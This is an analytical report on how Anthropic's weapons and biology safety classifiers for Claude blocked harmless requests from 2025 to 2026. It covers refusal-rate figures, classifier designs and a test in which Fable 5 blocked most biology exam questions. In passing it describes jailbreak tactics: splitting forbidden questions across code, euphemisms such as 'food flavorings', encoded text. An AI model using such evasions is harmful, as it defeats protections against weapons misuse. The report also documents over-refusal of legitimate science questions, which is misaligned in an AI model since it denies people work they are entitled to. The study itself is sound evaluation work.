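### Commit hashes, long instructions and biology

The two help pages for Sonnet 4.5 contain the most specific information about false positives from this period. In them, Anthropic lists three patterns that set off the classifiers by mistake.

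The first is text that looks like a cipher, such as Base64 (a way of writing files as ordinary letters and digits), hexadecimal sequences and git commit hashes. A commit hash is a string of random-looking characters that identifies a saved version in git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. Programmers paste such strings all the time, and coding assistants read them automatically. The classifiers probably block them because attackers hide forbidden questions in encoded text, which would also explain the rule against ciphers in the research version.

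The second pattern is long or complicated system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives Claude before a user types anything. Prompts with many nested conditions can look like an attempt to disguise what the developer wants. A business that carefully specified how its customer-service assistant should behave could trigger the classifiers without mentioning science.

Anthropic advises developers to rephrase requests to avoid biological and chemical topics if their application doesn't specifically need them. This may work for a recipe app, but it doesn't help biologists, whom Anthropic refers to its support team to ask about an exemption.

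On the same pages, Anthropic writes that the filters are not meant to block "general scientific discussion, educational content, or commonly available information". Its advice to be careful with biology suggests that they sometimes did. The company gives no counts, so it is unclear whether commit hashes or biology caused more mistaken blocks. The pages are still better evidence than most complaints, because Anthropic could see which filter had acted and had no reason to exaggerate its own mistakes, and an example as specific as a commit hash probably came from real cases.

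The pages also don't make clear what the filters cover. They mention all four types of CBRN weapon and warn about chemical as well as biological information. Anthropic may have extended the classifiers beyond biology by then, as it had said it might, or the pages may just repeat the broad wording of the launch announcement.

### Individual cases from 2025

In *The content policy of the upstream provider message*, an undated post on the feedback forum of Kagi, a search company whose assistant gives subscribers access to models from several developers, a user describes asking Sonnet 4.5 about a test that supposedly reveals a person's "true age". A volunteer puts a hand into a chamber of 500 mosquitoes, and a scientist counts how many land and feed and uses the ratio to determine the age. The prompt also joked about a dog judging the person's character. According to the post, Claude began to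 answer, but the text was replaced by an error message about the prompt triggering the upstream provider's content policy. The user sent the same prompt again and got a full answer, but the next message produced the same error.

A filter very probably caused this error, because a refusal by Claude would have arrived as ordinary text. The successful second attempt suggests that the filter was triggered by the answer. Claude words its answers differently each time, so a classifier that scores answers can block one and pass the next, while one that checks only the question would normally give the same result twice. The filter might have mistaken text about mosquitoes feeding on people for research on how insects spread disease. But the error message is Kagi's own and doesn't identify the filter, which may have been one of Anthropic's weapons classifiers or something else between Kagi and the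 model.

Complaints filed on GitHub by users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, have the same weakness. From July to September 2025, users filed about two or three complaints a month about wrongly refused requests, and from October they filed about five to seven a month. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, a summary of reporting by The Register, attributes the problem to a classifier that enforces Anthropic's acceptable use policy. That policy covers much more than weapons. One early complaint was about authorisation code from Claude.ai, which has no obvious connection with biology. The computational structural biology tasks that SC Media mentions involved Opus 4.7, in 2026.

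Complaints may have risen in October because Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September, brought the weapons filters to a cheaper model and so probably to many more programmers, whose work is full of commit hashes. Claude Code was also gaining users, and more users would file more complaints even if the filters' error rate stayed the same.

Biologists were using Claude by September 2025, when Anthropic (2025) named two biology products built on it: Benchling, which researchers use to structure their data, and Biomni, which speeds up bioinformatics analysis and helps to design experiments. The same article described the Opus 4 protections as narrowly focused. But Anthropic could exempt organisations it had vetted from some of the blocks, so the article doesn't show that such work went smoothly for everyone. A student with an ordinary subscription who wanted help with a virology assignment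 or a laboratory protocol would not have had that exemption.

The small number of documented cases is weak evidence that blocks were rare. Few people post publicly when a chatbot cuts off an answer, especially if the app offers another model at once, and those who do often can't tell what stopped it. If the classifiers wrongly blocked one request in 1,000, a million requests would produce 1,000 wrong blocks, and if one affected user in 500 complained on GitHub, there would be two complaints. A rate a hundred times lower would also produce two complaints if one affected user in five complained.

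## Did the refusal rate really fall in later versions?

Anthropic's classifiers very probably refused fewer harmless requests at the end of 2025 than at the start. But the company's best-known comparison, a fall from 0.38% to 0.05%, is a poor measure of the change. The rates it published in January 2026 for four successive systems show a fall of about a third, and the newest of the four refused more of them than the two before it.

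### Ten times fewer, then half as many

Anthropic first publicly claimed progress in September 2025, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, its announcement of that model. The company wrote that it had reduced the classifiers' false positives "by a factor of ten since we originally described them" and by a factor of two since releasing Opus 4 in May.

Anthropic gave no rates, so readers have to infer the starting points. The original description was presumably the research paper of early 2025, whose advertised figure was an increase of 0.38 percentage points for the chemical-weapons version. A tenth of that is 0.038, and Cunningham and colleagues later reported a refusal rate of 0.038% for their exchange classifier on production traffic. They reported nearly twice that, 0.073%, for the previous generation. Both of Anthropic's factors therefore fit if the older system guarded Opus 4 at launch and the exchange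 classifier had replaced it by September.

This is an inference from matching numbers. If it is right, 0.073%, or one query in about 1,370, is the launch rate that Anthropic left out of its reports in May. But the two systems don't match neatly, because the launch classifiers covered only biological weapons, while the older system in the paper had a constitution for all four CBRN types, at least when people were attacking it.

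The two factors also imply that most of the improvement came before Opus 4 was released, because a tenfold fall overall and a twofold fall since May mean a fivefold fall before May. The fivefold fall is less certain than the twofold one, because it comes from comparing a research filter for chemical weapons with a commercial filter for biological weapons, while the twofold fall apparently comes from comparing two systems in commercial use.

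Anthropic published these factors on the day it released Sonnet 4.5, so they can't be based on customers' use of that model. They are also compatible with the growing number of complaints from Claude Code users that autumn. If filtered traffic tripled while the refusal rate halved, the number of blocked requests would still rise by 50%.

### Judging an answer together with its question

The redesign that Cunningham and colleagues describe was mainly meant to improve security. Attackers had been splitting a forbidden question across the functions in a program, or having Claude refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". The old output classifier processed only the answer, so it could not detect what "food flavorings" stood for. The new exchange classifier first scores the user's prompt by itself, then uses the prompt as context while scoring the answer in batches of tokens as Claude writes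 it.

The same context can help an innocent user. A paragraph on how a toxin enters nerve cells is less alarming after a question about Botox treatment than after one about contaminating food. The researchers did not test this benefit separately, but the exchange classifier refused 0.038% of production traffic, compared with 0.073% for the old pair of classifiers. They had set both systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, so a more lenient threshold probably does not explain the difference.

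Context may not fully explain the drop in refusals. The old system had two classifiers, either of which could block an exchange by mistake, while the new system has one. The new classifier also uses a larger model to judge answers, and in the 2025 research larger classifiers generally blocked fewer chemistry exam questions. The new classifier made the system about 50% more expensive to run. Because it still scores the prompt first, it can block a harmless question that looks bad by itself before Claude has written anything that would make the question look less suspicious.

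### Escalating instead of refusing

To reduce the cost, the team put a smaller classifier in front. It screened everything and passed about 10% of traffic to a second classifier, roughly three times its size and built from Claude Haiku 4.5. In this two-stage cascade, the first classifier can raise an alarm but only the second can refuse:

refusal rate = share of traffic escalated × share of escalated exchanges refused

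The cascade refused 0.036% of production traffic. The first classifier flagged one query in ten and passed those exchanges to the second, which refused about 0.36% of them, or one in 280. If the first classifier had acted alone, every flag would have been a refusal. Because a flag only led to a second check, the engineers could set the first classifier's threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of attacks in their internal test data.

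In its post on the new system, Anthropic compared this to escalating a request to a manager, where the previous system might have refused a harmless one. The comparison describes the mechanism fairly, but the measured refusal rate fell only slightly, from 0.038% to 0.036%, because the exchange classifier had already achieved nearly the whole reduction. The cascade and some related engineering cut the computation required by a factor of 5.4 without increasing refusals.

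### A probe on Claude's activations

The final system replaces the small first classifier with the linear probe. For every token, the probe multiplies Claude's activations, which are long lists of numbers, by learned weights and adds up the results. The total is a score that is positive if the exchange looks harmful and negative if harmless. The probe needs almost no extra computation because Claude has to compute the activations anyway.

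In training, the team smoothed these scores with the 16-token average:

average score at token t = (score at t + score at t−1 + … + score at t−15) ÷ 16

Suppose that 15 tokens in a history essay score −4 and one, perhaps the name of a pathogen, scores +10. By itself, the +10 corresponds to a probability of harm above 99.9%. The average of all 16 scores is about −3.1, which corresponds to about 4%, so the essay continues. On live conversations, the probe uses a running average that gradually gives older tokens less weight, instead of the 16-token window, because the software then has to store only one number. The researchers tried other window lengths and found that about 16 tokens worked best.

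The second change affects how the probe learns from its errors. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, even though a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. For example, two conversations might open with the same paragraph on the structure of viruses, and only one might go on to discuss weapons. If every token counts equally in training, the probe learns to rate the shared opening as 50% likely to be harmful, because half of the examples that begin this way are. A student who asks about the structure of viruses would then start with that 50% rating, which is closer to the level that triggers a refusal.

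Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each position by how harmful the probe thinks the exchange is at that point:

weight at t = exp(average score at t) ÷ sum of exp(average score) over all positions

A position with an average score of +3 counts about 400 times as much as one at −3. In the harmful conversation, the probe can therefore rate the innocent opening as harmless with little penalty. In the harmless conversation, the highest-scoring position counts the most, so even a brief, confident false alarm is penalized heavily, which suits a filter that ends the answer at its first alarm.

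The evidence that these changes help is indirect. The researchers replayed about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, held the refusal rate on WildChat at 0.1%, and counted how many attacks got through. The probe with both changes missed the fewest. As with the permitted list in the 2025 research, the improvement was measured as more attacks caught rather than fewer refusals.

For scientists, the worry is the probe's higher flag rate on benign science, to which the paper gives a single sentence and no number. In the final system, the probe both decides which exchanges to escalate and supplies more than half of the final score:

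final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the limit were zero and the probe gave a chemistry question +2, the classifier would have to score it below about −2.4 for the combined system to allow it. The team combined the probe and the classifier because their scores on attacks agree less closely than those of two conventional classifiers, so each can correct some of the other's errors. This is a good reason to expect fewer false alarms from the pair than from the probe alone. But the researchers measured the agreement on attacks, and they report no separate refusal rate for harmless science questions under the combined system.

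### The rates on real traffic

The final system ran in shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated 5.5% of queries, and the system flagged 0.05%. Out of a million queries, that is 55,000 escalated and 500 that would have been refused, or fewer than one in 100 of the escalated queries.

Cunningham and colleagues also give production refusal rates for the three earlier systems:

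| System | Refused on production traffic | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Computing cost (last generation = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation (separate input and output classifiers) | 0.073% | 0.0187 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 0.0089 | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | 0.0088 | 27.8 |
| Final system (probe and classifier) | 0.050% | 0.0051 | 3.5 |

The final system's refusal rate was about 32% lower than the previous generation's, but about 39% higher than the cascade's. If the exchange classifier was the system behind the September announcement, the refusal rate rose between that announcement and the January paper.

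The rise is probably not due to chance. Anthropic does not publish how many queries the rates are based on, but even with only a million queries per system, the difference between 360 and 500 refusals would be far too large to be random. The difference between the cascade's 360 and the exchange classifier's 380 could easily be random at that volume.

Changes in what people were asking are a bigger worry. According to an appendix, the production rates come from the first week after each deployment, but the main text gives the final system's rate for a whole month of shadow deployment. Either way, the four rates come from different periods and perhaps from customers of different models. If many students were revising for biology exams during one of those periods, the refusal rate would rise even if the classifier stayed the same.

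The shadow deployment may also have missed some of the hardest cases. Sonnet 4.5 already had working filters that December, and Anthropic advised users to continue with Sonnet 4 after a block. A biologist who did so would have moved the rest of a difficult conversation out of the traffic used to test the new system, which would make the 0.05% slightly too low. Anthropic's post described the test only as a month of "deployment", which could mislead readers into thinking that customers had already experienced the lower rate.

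Anthropic had reasons to accept a higher refusal rate than the cascade's. The final system costs about an eighth as much to run. Expert attackers outside the bounty programme had also found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, though only with substantial effort and automated tools. The final system refuses about 140 more queries per million than the cascade did. Some of these may be real attacks that the cascade missed, but attempts to build weapons are presumably too rare to make up most of them.

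### The advertised drop of 87%

Anthropic's post compared the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from the original research and called the difference an 87% drop. It did not mention the rates of 0.073%, 0.038% and 0.036%. Others repeated the comparison, including the United Nations University blog post *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent*, which presents it as a fall in the "false positive rate".

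The arithmetic is right, but the two numbers differ in at least five ways besides the quality of the classifiers.

| | The 0.38% | The 0.05% | Effect on the apparent fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | chemical | CBRN | makes it look smaller |
| What counts | refusals added to Claude's own | everything the classifier flags | makes it look smaller |
| Unit | conversations | queries | makes it look larger |
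| Traffic | Claude.ai, free and Pro users | Sonnet 4.5 production traffic | unknown |
| Model protected | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | unknown |

The first two differences strengthen the case that the refusal rate fell. A filter for four kinds of weapon has more opportunities to make mistakes than a filter for one, and a flag rate includes blocks on requests that Claude would have declined anyway. The old figure would therefore have been higher if the earlier filter had covered all four kinds and the figure had been a flag rate.

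The difference in units has the opposite effect, which could be large. If blocks were independent, a rate of 0.05% per query would become about 0.38% per conversation with seven or eight queries. Real blocks cluster, so conversations would have to be longer to account for the whole difference between the two rates. Nobody outside Anthropic can work out the net effect. The refusal rate has probably fallen substantially since early 2025, but the 87% figure does not measure that fall.

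The fall from 0.073% to 0.050% is a better guide, because both figures are production refusal rates that seem to use the same definition, and both systems cover the same weapons. The paper is inconsistent about the earlier design's refusal rate, giving 0.38% in its introduction but 0.073% in its table, where the figure is for the team's own later implementation of that design. So Anthropic had already removed most of the refusals before it changed the architecture, presumably through better training data and different thresholds.

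### A rate that engineers partly choose

Any of these classifiers would refuse fewer requests with a higher threshold. The team set the threshold of the cascade's second classifier so that, on its own, it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, the same rate as the two earlier systems, but does not say how it set the final system's threshold. Anthropic could presumably have lowered the final system's refusal rate to the cascade's 0.036% by letting a few more attacks through.

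A low refusal rate is therefore weak evidence of a better classifier unless resistance to attack has held up. The researchers measured resistance by paying people to find jailbreaks, and counted a serious vulnerability whenever one attack got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Attackers found 13 of these in 695,000 queries against the previous generation, and eight in about 993,000 queries against the three newer systems together. The newer systems also refused less of the production traffic. Changing the threshold can't reduce both vulnerabilities and refusals, so the classifiers must have become better at telling harmful exchanges from harmless ones.

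The ranking among the newer systems is much less certain. Anthropic presents the final system as the most robust it has tested because attackers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 queries. If that system were only as good as the cascade, attackers would find 1.7 on average in that many queries, and they would find one or none about 48% of the time. The replay of past attacks is better evidence for Anthropic's ranking, because a probe combined with a classifier let through clearly fewer attacks than either did alone. The researchers chose the weights for each combination using the same attacks they tested it on, which usually makes the result look better than it is, but equal weights did nearly as well.

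Cunningham and colleagues suggest that artificial examples written specifically to teach the filter the boundary between harmful and harmless requests could further reduce false alarms. These examples would probably help scientists most, since everyday chat already rarely sets off the filter.

### What Anthropic's system cards count

Anthropic publishes a system card about the testing of each release. Most of the refusal rates in the cards for later models cover only Claude's own refusals and leave out the classifiers.

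Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 is typical in that it reports how often models refuse harmless requests but has no section on how often classifiers block them. Anthropic gave several models harmless test prompts on sensitive subjects in six languages. Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of them, Opus 4.1 refused 0.13% and Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.05%. The classifier's flag rate on Sonnet 4.5 traffic also happened to be 0.05%, but that figure is the share of customers' queries that a filter would have stopped.

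Outside readers naturally focus on the model card's figure. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the rise to 0.23% as "importantly worse" but acceptable, especially if users can get past a mistaken refusal by explaining their request. That works when Claude itself refuses, because Claude can reconsider, but a classifier just scores the explanation as more text.

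These rates also depend heavily on the test. In the card for the next model, Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 refused 0.83% of harmless prompts, up from 0.23%. The model was the same, but Anthropic had added Hindi and a set of prompts about high-yield explosives to the test. It also tried a harder test in English, with long justifications or academic framing around harmless questions. Sonnet 4.5 refused 8.5% of these, compared with 0.09% on the standard test. In one example, a medical student preparing a presentation asked for common symptoms of chemical exposure. Sonnet 4.5 declined, citing the detailed backstory as one reason for suspicion, while Opus 4.6 answered. Sonnet 4.5 itself may therefore have refused scientists more often when they carefully explained their projects, regardless of the classifiers.

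By 2026 the difference between the two kinds of refusal had become very large. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, released in June, the company added classifiers for biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and other topics to the weapons filters it already used. Anthropic accepted that the broader biology filter would produce many false positives. Yet Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor, Fable 5.1, reports that Fable 5 refused only 0.01% of harmless prompts when developers used it without extra instructions, and that Fable 5.1 refused none. Anthropic ran those tests without the additional safeguards it applies in production, so the near-zero rates don't show how often the filters will block biologists.

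The Fable 5.1 card does include classifier blocks for one field, cybersecurity. Anthropic sampled security-related traffic from two earlier models, had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions, and compared how many of them each model's classifiers blocked. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked far fewer than Fable 5's, though still more than Claude Opus 5's. This comes close to measuring the false-positive rate in cybersecurity, and is much more useful to people working in that field than an average over all traffic.

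Some of the improvement in cybersecurity comes from a change in the rules. Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 let users look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5 blocked. thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic said the Opus 5 classifiers would trigger 85% less often, and that on one benchmark the rate fell from 42% to 5%. More permissive rules would make a classifier trigger less often even if it made just as many mistakes. The card for Fable 5.1 also defines false positives as uses "the classifier is not intended to block", which leaves out the harmless work that Anthropic blocks on purpose as a safety margin. A lower false-positive rate in this sense would not help a security researcher whose work falls within that margin. The card has no comparable section for biology, where Anthropic had chosen a wide margin in June.

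## Why did Claude Fable 5 block most biology questions, and what has changed since?

Biologists were already running into the filters in spring 2026, before Fable 5 came out. About three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, AI Productivity's *Opus 4.7 Classifiers Are Silently Terminating Biology and Cybersecurity Conversations* described virologists, biology teachers and security researchers whose chats with the model kept stopping. The article names none of these people, so it is poor evidence of how common the problem was. In its "Chat paused" notice from May, Anthropic admitted that Opus 4.7's filters sometimes stop safe chats, which is better evidence that the problem existed.

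AI Productivity also claims that the classifiers run before Claude has fully processed a conversation, so a user's profession and earlier messages can't influence them. That is doubtful, because the exchange classifiers that Anthropic described in January score each answer in the context of the prompt. If stating a profession didn't help, a simpler explanation is that an attacker can also claim to be a virologist. Users reportedly got around the blocks by switching to Sonnet 4.6, a less capable model that answered the same questions.

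Anthropic deliberately blocked nearly all biology questions on Claude Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026. The blocks on Opus 4.7 were presumably side effects of filters aimed at weapons.

### From novices to expert teams

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced a single model under two names. Fable 5 is open to everyone and has extra filters. Mythos 5 lacks some of these filters and is available only to organisations that Anthropic has vetted.

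Fable 5 kept the existing weapons filters, and Anthropic added classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). The older filters react to content that looks like help with a weapon, but the new biology and chemistry classifier reacted to almost anything on those subjects.

Anthropic designed its 2025 filters to stop non-experts from making known weapons. By the time of Fable 5, it was also worried about well-funded teams of experts trying to develop new ones. In the system card, it concluded that the model fell short of its formal threshold for this danger, which is the ability to stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists. But it called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models", and thought the model could probably speed up such a team and materially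 improve its chances. So it imposed the broad filter anyway.

The strongest single piece of evidence came from an exercise on a beneficial problem. Six PhD biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop fungus. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

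Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage, but six teams are too few to establish that. If the two kinds of team were equally good, generalists would take the top two places one time in five, and they would sometimes do so even if specialists still had a modest advantage. The time saved is more convincing, though it is based on the graders' estimates.

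Expert attackers are much harder to filter out than novices, who have to ask revealing questions. A trained team can ask for one piece of virology or protein design at a time, in the same words as any other laboratory. Anthropic gives two examples of beneficial work that closely resembles harmful work. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work on the toxic parts of snake venom.

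This is an argument for blocking research questions but not homework, since a state weapons programme doesn't need help with school topics such as natural selection. Anthropic blocked homework because it did not yet have a classifier that could reliably separate schoolwork from research.

### A broad filter in June or a narrow one later

Anthropic wrote in August that it had "intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked". It said the alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months while it refined the classifier. That estimate seems fair, since the refined classifier arrived 59 days after the launch, although Anthropic might have finished sooner if the release had depended on it.

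This trade-off clearly benefited programmers. Biologists benefited less, because questions about their own subject went to a model they already had.

Few people used the launch filter for the full 59 days. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic suspended access to both models on 12 June, three days after launch, following a US government export-control directive. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a later announcement that the company had restored access to Fable 5.

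At launch, Anthropic said that the new safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure covers all of the new classifiers together, so it could be accurate even if nearly all biology questions were blocked. If biology and chemistry made up 2% of sessions, the filter could have stopped every one of them and the overall rate could still have been well below 5%.

The 5% also can't be compared directly with January's 0.05% flag rate, which was per query rather than per session. If each query were flagged independently, a 0.05% rate would affect about 5% of 100-query sessions.

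### What a fallback looks like

When one of the new classifiers triggers, a less capable fallback model usually answers instead. At launch this was Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's newest Opus model. By August the fallback for biology was Opus 5, which Anthropic chose because it is weaker at biology than Fable 5. Opus 5 is newer than Fable 5, although The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* calls it older.

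According to Anthropic's system card, the web, desktop and mobile apps switch models automatically and name the new one. Requests from developers' own software fail unless the developer has set up a fallback. The same classifier decision can therefore give a student a slightly weaker answer in the app but stop a company's automated pipeline.

A fallback does much less harm than an outright block. Someone who asked Fable 5 about their cholesterol results in June got an answer from Opus 4.8, which had been the best generally available Claude model a day earlier, so they lost only Fable 5's improvement over it. A switch in the middle of a long task is worse, because a different model has to take over half-finished work. The Next Web reports that harmless requests from various users triggered the safeguards, and that some sessions stopped partway through.

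People soon joked about how broad the filter was. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions would move a user down to Opus 4.8. The Next Web quotes an observer who said that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Neither remark includes figures on how often the filter blocked questions.

### A test with 120 exam questions

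An unsigned and undated report, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, does contain counts. The testers took the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, the multiple-choice exam that Anthropic's researchers had used in 2025. They chose three subjects with no connection to weapons, three that border on biology or chemistry, and two that they expected the filters to target. They asked Fable 5 each question in a new Claude Code session and told it to reply with only the letter of the answer. Then they repeated the test with Opus 4.8.

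Fable 5 blocked 43 of the 120 questions and Opus 4.8 blocked none. The exact 95% confidence intervals in the table were calculated for this report from the testers' counts.

| Subject | Blocked on Fable 5 | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 100% | 78–100% |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 73% | 45–92% |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 60% | 32–84% |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 53% | 27–79% |
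| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0% | 0–22% |
| High-school mathematics | 0 of 15 | 0% | 0–22% |
| Philosophy | 0 of 15 | 0% | 0–22% |
| Econometrics | 0 of 15 | 0% | 0–22% |

The interval for high-school biology is easy to check. If the filter blocked a share p of all such questions, the chance of it blocking 15 out of 15 would be p multiplied by itself 15 times. The lower limit is the value of p at which that chance drops to 2.5%:

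p¹⁵ = 0.025, so p = 0.025^(1/15) ≈ 0.78

Even on the most favourable reading, the filter blocked more than three quarters of questions at this level. One was about giraffes and natural selection, and another was about electrons in the chain of reactions that gives cells their energy. The blocked chemistry questions included one on infrared spectroscopy, a routine way of working out a molecule's structure. In 2025, the research classifier for chemical weapons blocked 1.5% of MMLU's chemistry questions. Those questions were selected differently, but 60% is still 40 times as high.

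Claude had to reply with a single letter, which can't help anyone build a weapon. The classifier must therefore have reacted to the question or to Claude's reasoning before the answer, in effect blocking the subject.

The testers emphasise that the filter blocked high-school biology more often than virology, but the samples are too small to be sure of this. It blocked all 15 biology questions and 11 of the 15 virology questions. If the four questions it let through had been distributed at random, all four would have fallen in the same subject about one time in ten. It is safer to conclude that the filter blocked most questions in both subjects and showed no sign of going easier on schoolwork.

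The headline block rate of 36% is the least useful number in the report because it depends on which subjects the testers picked. In the three bordering subjects, the filter blocked 32 of 45 questions, or 71%. Adding five more subjects like philosophy would have lowered the overall rate to 22%. The headline rate also counts the virology blocks as false positives, although the testers had expected the filter to target that subject.

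The design is otherwise good. Both models received the same questions through the same program, so the difference must come from something specific to Fable 5. The model itself is an unlikely cause, since Anthropic's tests found that Fable 5 almost never declined harmless prompts when the extra safeguards were off. The testers also sorted the results automatically by error message, so they had no opportunity to bias the counts.

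The report still deserves some caution because it is anonymous. Its intervals also assume that the 15 questions were drawn at random, but the testers took the first 15. If questions on the same topic sit next to each other in the exam file, the true uncertainty is larger. The testers warn that Anthropic can adjust the classifier at any time without changing the model. They probably ran the test in the first weeks after the launch, since they compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8.

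Still, the result fits Anthropic's announcement that most requests about biology and chemistry would fall back. The test found that most of them were stopped, and that the block applied even to school-level questions. None of the 45 questions in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics triggered it, which puts the block rate in those subjects below about 8%.

The zero for computer security doesn't show that the cybersecurity filter was accurate. MMLU questions test concepts, whereas Anthropic aimed that filter at tasks such as writing exploits. It may have blocked programmers' harmless requests much more often than the results on these 15 questions suggest.

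In this test, Claude Code returned an error instead of falling back to Opus 4.8. The error said that the request appeared to violate Anthropic's usage policy, even when the question was about giraffes. The testers warn that when several AI agents work together, one such error can make the whole job fail. Blocked exam questions also affected Fable 5's published results. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the model refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult general test.

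### The August rewrite

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic replaced the launch filter with a narrower one. Anthropic says that over several weeks its staff had rewritten the classifier constitution and described the harmless uses of biology in detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. Then they checked that it would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. In the 2025 research, adding wrongly blocked topics to the permitted list had also reduced false positives.

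After the update, Fable 5 was supposed to answer far more questions about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork, and to help doctors and nurses with more clinical tasks. It still blocked virology, toxicology, molecular design and other dual-use research. Anthropic said Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development", and promised vetted researchers access by another route.

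Some questions fall on both sides of that line. A doctor who asks how to treat an overdose, for example, is asking about both clinical care and toxicology. The announcement does not specify how such questions are handled, and mistakes may now be most likely on them.

### The safety margin

Anthropic still blocks some harmless questions deliberately because they fall within the safety margin it keeps next to dual-use work. This margin covered most of biology at launch, but the August update narrowed it.

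A margin makes sense because classifier scores are imprecise. For example, if half of all dual-use requests score below 0.8 and only 5% score below 0.6, a threshold of 0.8 would miss half of them, while a threshold of 0.6 would miss only one in 20. But the lower threshold would also block every harmless request that scores between 0.6 and 0.8. With a more accurate classifier, Anthropic could use a smaller margin.

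The update probably combined better accuracy with looser rules. Anthropic says the classifier had become better at telling benign from dual-use queries, but the company had also written new rules about what to let through. The announcement describes the two changes together, so readers can't tell how much each contributed.

In August, Anthropic still counted blocks within the margin as false positives and wrote that some would inevitably remain. The Fable 5.1 system card, released a few weeks later, defined false positives more narrowly, so these blocks arguably no longer count.

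### What fell by 85%?

The best-known figure from the August update is a drop of about 85% in biology-related fallbacks across Anthropic's products, measured in the company's own testing. If the test used a realistic mix of requests, at least that share of the launch filter's biology fallbacks were on questions that Anthropic was willing to let Fable 5 answer two months later. Most of the people affected were therefore probably not doing the kind of research that had worried the company.

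Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September announcement of the next version, describes the same improvement more narrowly. It says the safeguards "fire 85% less often for benign requests related to elementary biology and medical questions", whereas the August wording covers all biology fallbacks.

The difference matters for estimating how many everyday questions the filter still blocks. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 biology requests, 900 are everyday questions and 100 are professional research. This example assumes that the launch filter blocked all 1,000 and that the new one still blocks all the research.

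| | Everyday questions blocked | Research blocked | All blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 900 of 900 | 100 of 100 | 1,000 |
| After August, if all biology fallbacks fell by 85% | 50 of 900 (5.6%) | 100 of 100 | 150 |
| After August, if only everyday blocks fell by 85% | 135 of 900 (15%) | 100 of 100 | 235 |

Under the second reading, the filter still blocks about one everyday question in seven, nearly three times as many as under the first. The real mix of requests is surely different, and the launch filter did let some questions through. But under either reading, a very high block rate can fall by a large percentage and still be high enough for users to notice.

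People outside Anthropic could easily check either claim by repeating the 120-question test. Under the September wording, they should find about two of the 15 high-school biology questions blocked instead of all 15, a difference large enough to detect even in a sample that small.

For a virologist, neither reading offers much. In the table, the research column does not change.

### Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2

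Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September 2026 with the biology safeguards unchanged. Anthropic had found the new model more capable but judged, with some uncertainty, that it was still below the threshold for replacing rare experts. The release improved the cybersecurity safeguards instead, and Anthropic expected Claude Code users to see about 60% fewer interventions per session than under Fable 5's earlier safeguards.

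Biology blocks fell again with Fable 5.2, which Anthropic announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports the company's figures from early testing in Claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork. Compared with Fable 5.1, biology blocks fell by about 40%, cybersecurity blocks by about 60%, and blocks overall by about 55%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

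These figures are changes in the total number of blocks, so they do not directly measure false positives. Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched* reports the 55% as a fall in "unneeded" blocks, which would be false positives. Help Net Security's version doesn't include that qualification and is safer to use. Anthropic itself blurs the distinction in its September announcement, which describes the 60% improvement in cybersecurity once as fewer false positives and once as fewer interventions of any kind.

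The three percentages also give a rough idea of how much of the blocking concerned biology. If cybersecurity and biology accounted for all the blocks on Fable 5.1, the overall fall is an average of the two, weighted by their shares:

0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%

About a quarter of the blocks would then have been for biology. All three inputs are rounded, and small changes to them change the result a lot, so biology's share could have been anywhere from almost nothing to about half. Still, by autumn the filters seem to have been interrupting security work more often than biology.

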